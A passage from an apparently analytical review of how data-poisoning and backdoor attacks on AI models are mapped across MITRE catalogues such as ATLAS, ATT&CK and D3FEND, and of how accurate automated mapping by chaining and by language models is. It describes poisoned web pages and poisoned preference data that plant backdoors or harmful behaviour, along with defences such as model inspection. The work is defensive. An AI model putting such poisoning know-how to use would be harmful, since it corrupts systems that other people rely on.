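MITRE may not have filled in the blank page yet. The word "yet" in its notice is weak evidence of this, because every blank page has the same wording. The blank pages for ATLAS entries that involve no learned behaviour are better evidence. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* covers models and datasets containing malware that can run when somebody loads the file. D3FEND has had artifacts and defences for malicious files for years, so an editor could fill in that page quickly. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Ontology* mentions an attacker who reads a configuration file, and D3FEND's founding paper lists configuration files as an example artifact.

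MITRE has also filled similar gaps elsewhere. It imported ATT&CK's techniques for industrial control systems in the same release as the ATLAS ones, and by July 2026 had added mappings for them from T0800 to T0895. In a comment beside one empty row of its *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings*, MITRE promised a taxonomy of ways to harden source code, and it added such techniques in December 2024. In the same document, MITRE treats user training as outside D3FEND's model, so it distinguishes between work it has postponed and work it does not intend to do.

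SPARTA provides the best evidence for a harder problem. MITRE added links between SPARTA's attacks and D3FEND's artifacts in March and July 2026, but on August 25 its entry for *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* still had no artifacts. Since the editors had already been working on SPARTA, they may have left the entry blank because they found nothing suitable to link it to, though a missing Training Set artifact would be enough to explain that.

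Learned behaviour fits D3FEND's definition of an artifact. MITRE's *Digital Artifact* includes summaries of the "properties of other artifacts", and a planted behaviour is a property of the weights. However, it is difficult to find something that a defence can examine. In Help Net Security's interview about software weaknesses, *Modeling organizations’ defensive mechanisms with MITRE D3FEND*, a member of the project explained that the team first identifies which component has the weakness and then infers countermeasures from it. With a poisoned model, a defender can identify the weights file but generally not the part of it that holds the backdoor. Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022) describes the behaviour of such a model as "an execution mechanism keyed by data rather than code".

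But a defence does not need to locate the backdoor within the file. eCampusOntario, a Canadian provider of open textbooks, defines model inspection as analysing a model before deployment to determine whether somebody has implanted a backdoor. This defence takes the whole model as its input, so D3FEND could link it to an artifact for the weights. Another artifact, for the model's outputs, would cover tests that look for strange answers. With these two artifacts and a Training Set, D3FEND could suggest useful defences without treating learned behaviour as an artifact, so the page seems to be blank mostly because the work is unfinished.

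The delay would still be missing, because "may-detect" does not indicate when a defence has to operate. For poisoning, this timing varies widely. A filter on incoming text has to be running when the crawler collects the page, while model inspection is possible only after training. Since April 2025, D3FEND has been able to record that one event precedes another, and MITRE could use this to place the crawl, the training run and the release in order.

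## Mappings made by chaining and by language models

Comparing two catalogues entry by entry is slow, and somebody has to repeat the work whenever either one changes. One quicker method follows existing links from catalogue to catalogue and treats the two ends as connected. A second gives a language model a description of an attack and asks for the matching technique. However, a chain of reasonable links can connect two unrelated attacks, and a language model can return a valid identifier for the wrong attack. Three recent studies used these methods, but none was designed to test whether automated mapping preserves the meaning of a poisoning attack.

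### From weakness to technique

The best-known public chain runs from CWE, the list of flaws that make software insecure, through CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, to ATT&CK. A CAPEC entry lists CWE weaknesses that the attack can exploit, and some entries also name an ATT&CK technique. Vulnerability databases often give vulnerabilities a CWE label, so a program can get from the label to a technique in two steps without reading the vulnerability's description.

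This works well for some attacks. A website that accepts very short passwords has the weakness Weak Password Requirements (CWE-521). CAPEC's Password Brute Forcing entry describes an attack that exploits that weakness, and it links to ATT&CK's Password Guessing. All three entries concern the same problem.

Data poisoning is harder to place at the start of the chain. CWE has a few entries on machine learning, including one on recognition systems that mishandle deliberately altered inputs (CWE-1039) and one on text that reaches a language model's prompt without proper checks (CWE-1427). Both concern inputs to a finished model, so neither covers a developer training on poisoned text.

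A more general weakness, Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data (CWE-349), fits better. It covers software that receives untrusted data mixed with trusted data and treats both alike, which is roughly what the crawler in the running example does. A chain from this weakness does reach ATT&CK. CAPEC links the weakness to Cache Poisoning, in which an attacker plants false entries in a computer's store of recent answers, and links that pattern to ATT&CK's ARP Cache Poisoning. In this technique, an intruder on a local network gives other computers false hardware addresses so that their traffic passes through the intruder's machine.

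The chain ends at a different attack that also has "poisoning" in its name. This attack happens inside the victim's network, takes effect almost at once and involves no training. A defender who followed the chain would monitor network traffic rather than inspect the training data.

### When links can be joined

The five mapping relations show why this happens. We can apply them to a weakness by treating it as the set of attacks that exploit it. Several attack patterns may exploit the same weakness, and one pattern may work against any of several weaknesses, so a link between a pattern and a weakness usually means only that their sets of attacks overlap.

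Suppose there are just four attacks in the world.

- *p*: somebody publishes poisoned web pages.
- *e*: an intruder edits stored training documents.
- *f*: an intruder falsifies stored payment records.
- *g*: a clerk forges a paper cheque.

Data poisoning is then {*p*, *e*}, stored data manipulation is {*e*, *f*} and payment fraud is {*f*, *g*}. Stored data manipulation shares *e* with data poisoning and *f* with payment fraud, but data poisoning and payment fraud have no attack in common. A program that joined the two links would wrongly map data poisoning to payment fraud.

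Some combinations are safer. The table gives the relations between *A* and *C* that remain possible once the two links are known.

| *A* to *B* | *B* to *C* | *A* to *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same as *B* to *C* |
| Narrower | Narrower | Narrower |
| Narrower | Unrelated | Unrelated |
| Overlapping | Narrower | Narrower or overlapping |
| Narrower | Overlapping | Narrower, overlapping or unrelated |
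| Overlapping | Overlapping | Any of the five |

The order of the links matters. If *A* overlaps with *B* and *B* lies inside *C*, then *C* also includes the attacks that *A* shares with *B*. But if *A* lies inside *B* and *B* only overlaps with *C*, then *A* and *C* may have no attacks in common.

Software can therefore use the typed relations that Scarfone and colleagues set out in NIST's guidance (IR 8477) to decide which links it may join. A link labelled only "maps to" or "related-to" is not specific enough for that decision. At best it means "overlapping", and if one entry overlaps a second and the second overlaps a third, the first and third could be related in any way or not at all.

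SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System) is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for linking vocabularies such as library subject headings. Under its rules, if *A* has an "exactMatch" link to *B* and *B* has one to *C*, software may conclude that *A* and *C* match exactly. The rules do not allow the same step for "closeMatch" links, because small differences could add up across several vocabularies.

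SKOS also has "broadMatch" and "narrowMatch", whose direction is easy to misread. "*A* broadMatch *B*" means that *B* is the broader concept, so a sub-technique would have a broadMatch link to its parent. If *A* has a broadMatch link to *B*, and *B* has one to *C*, then *C* is somewhere above *A* in the hierarchy, which SKOS records with a separate relation. SKOS has no exact equivalent of NIST's "intersects with", so NIST's relations are more precise for an entry such as ATLAS's Training Data Poisoning, which only overlaps with its nearest ATT&CK counterparts.

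Even a valid chain can lose detail. Clean-label backdoor poisoning is narrower than backdoor poisoning through training data, which is narrower than data poisoning. The chain correctly places clean-label backdoor poisoning under data poisoning, but a reader who sees only "data poisoning" will not learn that the attack used a trigger.

### A classifier trained on chained labels

Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, used the CWE–CAPEC–ATT&CK chain to produce training data. Their program, a course project at the University of Ottawa, turns a system's design into a ranked list of security controls. It finds known vulnerabilities in the system's software, predicts which ATT&CK techniques could exploit them, and looks up controls against those techniques. For Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, it suggests techniques including Exploit Public-Facing Application and controls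 such as checking input.

This process would not cover the running example, because the program starts from vulnerabilities that have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw in a particular product. An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages does not need such a flaw.

Radaideh and Khreis used the chain for the middle step, from vulnerability to technique. They assembled about 191,000 pairs of vulnerabilities and techniques, mostly by following links through CWE and CAPEC, and added a small number of pairs made by experts. They then trained a classifier to predict techniques from the vulnerability's description, merging sub-techniques into 105 parent techniques.

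On a held-out part of the data, 77.0% of the techniques that the classifier assigned were correct according to the labels (its precision), and it found 74.4% of those it should have assigned (its recall). The usual way to combine the two is

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.757. This "micro" score pools all the predictions, so common techniques dominate it. The "macro" score, which gives every technique equal weight, was only 0.383, and the classifier scored zero on at least ten techniques for which it had too few examples.

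The 0.757 mainly measures how well the classifier reproduced the chain's labels, because the test labels appear to come largely from the same chain as the training labels. If the chain consistently assigns the wrong technique, a classifier that learns the mistake will score well. Radaideh and Khreis also chose the classifier's cut-off on the test data, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new cases.

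One of the classifier's best results, a score of 0.837 on Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), illustrates the problem. The classifier had thousands of examples of T1027, many of which probably came from Improper Input Validation (CWE-20), a very common label. CAPEC links CWE-20 to a pattern about disguising input in an alternative encoding, and links that pattern to T1027. But T1027 describes attackers who encode or encrypt their files to hide them from security tools. An input validation flaw can be exploited without hiding any files, for example by entering a negative number that crashes the program.

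The expert mappings provide a more independent test. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense had created 806 mapping records linking ATT&CK techniques to 419 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Radaideh and Khreis used these records to test two alternatives to the classifier. The first is a program that ranks techniques by how closely their descriptions resemble the vulnerability's description. The second is Gemma-4 26B, a language model they ran on a local server, which receives the vulnerability's description and a list of 214 technique names and returns up to five. The table shows how often the top results included at least one of the experts' techniques.

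| Method | Vulnerabilities tested | First result | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 45 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| SecureBERT | 45 | 0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| SecureBERT, further trained on expert pairs | 45 | 2.2% | 8.9% | 22.2% |
| ATTACK-BERT | 45 | 2.2% | 26.7% | 35.6% |
| ATTACK-BERT, further trained on expert pairs | 45 | 4.4% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| MiniLM | 45 | 11.1% | 44.4% | 57.8% |
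| Gemma-4 26B | 419 | 51.8% | 78.3% | – |
| Gemma-4 26B with hints from the chain | 419 | 51.8% | 73.3% | – |

MiniLM, a small general-purpose model, did better than the models built for security text. But with 45 test cases, a single vulnerability changes a score by 2.2 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the upper rows mean little.

The last two rows are the closest the study comes to testing the chain against expert judgement. Adding the chain's suggested techniques to Gemma's prompt did not change the accuracy of its first answers, but its lists of five became less accurate by five percentage points, or about 21 vulnerabilities. On a second set of 302 vulnerabilities, the loss was 0.4 points, or roughly one vulnerability. The suggestions may have pushed correct answers off the lists, and the longer prompt may also have contributed, but a useful chain should have improved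 the results either way.

Gemma's 78.3% also comes from a lenient measure, in which one match out of several was enough. Its recall on the same vulnerabilities was 35.4%, so it missed most of the techniques the experts listed. The classifier's 0.757 is not comparable with these figures because it comes from different data with different labels.

For the final step, from techniques to controls, Radaideh and Khreis look up controls in an existing table covering 470 techniques and report a precision of 1.0. They treat that table as the correct answer, so the lookup could hardly have scored lower. The score shows that the program read the table properly, but it is not evidence that the table is right.

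### Counting mapped threats

Some evaluations measure only how many threats were assigned a technique. AegisShield, a tool that Grofsky (2025) developed for small organisations without security specialists, uses generative AI to list the threats to a planned system and map them to ATT&CK. Grofsky evaluated it with 243 threats from 15 published case studies and more than 8,000 that the tool generated, and reports an 85.4% success rate in mapping threats to ATT&CK techniques.

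The results divide threats into "mapped" and "unmapped", which shows how often the tool gives an analyst somewhere to start. The *p*-value reported with the rate (below 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation for it, but does not show that the mapped techniques were correct.

A separate test compared the wording of the tool's threats with that of threats written by experts. It converted each text into a list of numbers and measured how nearly the lists pointed in the same direction (cosine similarity). By this measure, the tool's threats were close in meaning to the experts'. But the test compared only the descriptions of the threats, and a well-described threat can still be mapped to the wrong technique.

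A mapping rate can mislead because it counts incorrect mappings as well as correct ones. Suppose two tools each receive 100 threats, ten of which involve poisoned web pages, and both map the other 90 correctly. The first tool leaves the ten unmapped because no general ATT&CK entry describes them, and it scores 90%. The second maps them to Data Manipulation and scores 100%, but analysts who follow those ten mappings reach a page about file permissions and backups. A program that assigned Data Manipulation to every threat would also score 100%.

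The same caution applies to the Anthropic study in which every observation fitted an ATT&CK entry, since whoever does the mapping may be willing to interpret the entries broadly to make observations fit.

AegisShield's mapping rate combines all kinds of threat, with no separate result for poisoning. The tool uses STRIDE, which sorts threats into six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Data poisoning would most naturally go under tampering, along with altered bank records and modified programs, so a high mapping rate for tampering would not show that the tool handles poisoning well.

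### GPT-4o and the literature on attacks

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, used a language model on a collection that does include poisoning. They randomly sampled 300 of the 4,820 scientific articles that their search returned. Software retrieved and ranked relevant passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted attack methods, vulnerabilities and the stages of a model's life that these affect. The sample yielded 55 attack methods, 21 vulnerabilities and nine stages.

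Foundjem and colleagues also report 26 attack scenarios that were missing from ATLAS. Twelve come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures and misuse, and 14 come from well-known research papers that they had picked as starting points for their search. The scenarios are new cases for ATLAS but may not involve new techniques, because the table that lists them uses technique names that ATLAS already had, such as Craft Adversarial Data. "Not in ATLAS" could therefore mean either that the catalogue lacks a case study of an attack or that it lacks a way to describe the attack.

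They made several checks, but on other parts of the work.

| What they checked | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the stage and system layer that a flaw affects | Two professionals agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.93) | Whether the attack technique was right |
| Sorting 200 vulnerabilities into eight threat classes | Macro *F*₁ rose from 0.71 to 0.87 when GPT-4o reviewed uncertain cases | Whether techniques extracted from articles were right |
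| Links between attack methods and stages of a model's life | Experts reviewed them | How many errors the experts found |

The second result is encouraging for the use of language models as reviewers. A simpler model made the first attempt, then GPT-4o reviewed the 73 cases in which that model was least confident and changed 43. However, according to one footnote, the team fixed the confidence threshold before testing on these 200 cases, while according to another, they used the cases to tune it. If the second footnote is correct, the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

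Some of the mappings are doubtful. Foundjem and colleagues list identifiers for six kinds of attack on language models and present them as ATLAS identifiers, but they lack the "AML.T" prefix that ATLAS technique identifiers have. The numbers belong to ATT&CK techniques that mostly have little to do with the attacks listed.

| Identifier in the study | Name in the study | ATT&CK technique with that number |
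|---|---|---|
| DIS-T1525 | Prompt Manipulation | Implant Internal Image |
| IMP-T1565 | Adversarial Training | Data Manipulation |
| EXF-T1040 | Model Parameter Extraction | Network Sniffing |
| EXF-T1041 | Model Extraction | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

The second row concerns data poisoning. Developers often train a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better, and an attacker can poison those judgements so that the model learns to give harmful answers. The study calls this technique Adversarial Training, which normally refers to a defence in which developers train a model on hostile examples to make it more robust. The study recommends that defence elsewhere, so an analyst who relied on the name would mistake the attack for the defence. Looking up the number would lead the analyst to ATT&CK's advice on stored and transmitted data.

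An automatic check may not catch such errors. One published record of GPT-4o's reasoning includes the statement "IMP-T1645 exists in ATLAS" before the final label, although that identifier does not have the ATLAS form either. A program that compared each identifier with MITRE's current list would have rejected it, but would still accept a real identifier assigned to the wrong attack.

The account of the VirusTotal case shows how the meaning of a poisoning attack can change even when the tactic names are right. In the retelling by Foundjem and colleagues, the attacker exploits valid accounts or remote services to gain unauthorised access, and finally secures "prolonged access to the compromised system". These descriptions fit Initial Access and Persistence in an ordinary intrusion, but in MITRE's summary the attacker only submitted files to a public service. The ATT&CK meanings of the tactic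 names seem to have carried over into the retelling.

The study also uses a form of chaining. It builds a network of vulnerabilities, products and attack techniques, and a second model passes information along the links to estimate how severe each vulnerability is. One type of link, meaning "same exploit mechanism", joins a vulnerability to a technique if the word overlap between their descriptions exceeds 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a low threshold for claiming that two things work in the same way, since descriptions of poisoned training files and corrupted document files could share that many words. The model passes information across two links, so errors can spread in the way the SKOS rule for close matches is meant to prevent. These errors may matter little for a rough estimate of severity, which the team tested separately, but the links would be a poor basis for telling a defender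 what kind of attack took place.

### Testing a mapping for its meaning

Of these studies, only Foundjem and colleagues' clearly includes poisoning, and its accuracy figures do not show whether the poisoning mappings were correct. Radaideh and Khreis mapped software vulnerabilities, and Grofsky reported a rate for threats in general. Newer language models may well do better than Gemma-4 26B or GPT-4o, but a mapping rate would still measure the same thing.

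Agreement with experts is a stronger measure, but it can also give a high score to a poor match. If the experts have to choose an ATT&CK technique for the poisoned web pages, they may choose Supply Chain Compromise because nothing else is closer. A language model that gives the same answer will get a full score, even though that entry does not mention training.

A suitable test would give the mapper pairs of attacks that are described in similar words but need different responses. One pair could be the poisoned web pages and the intruder who edits a training folder. Another could be a document used to train a model and one that the model only processes while answering. The mapper would have to name the relation as well as the entry, but could answer "no suitable entry". Someone who had not seen the original attack would then read the chosen entry and try to state the attack's five properties.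 This would take longer than counting identifiers, but a few dozen well-chosen attacks could expose most of the errors described above.

The case for automated mapping is strongest for large collections. The US National Vulnerability Database gained 44,010 records in 2025, according to Radaideh and Khreis, and people cannot map them all by hand. They sensibly recommend treating the program's output as hypotheses for an analyst to check. ATLAS has only about a hundred techniques, so people can compare each one with ATT&CK. A language model would be more useful to ATLAS's editors for a monthly check that flags links whose definitions have changed, such as the reference to TA0005 that now leads to Stealth.
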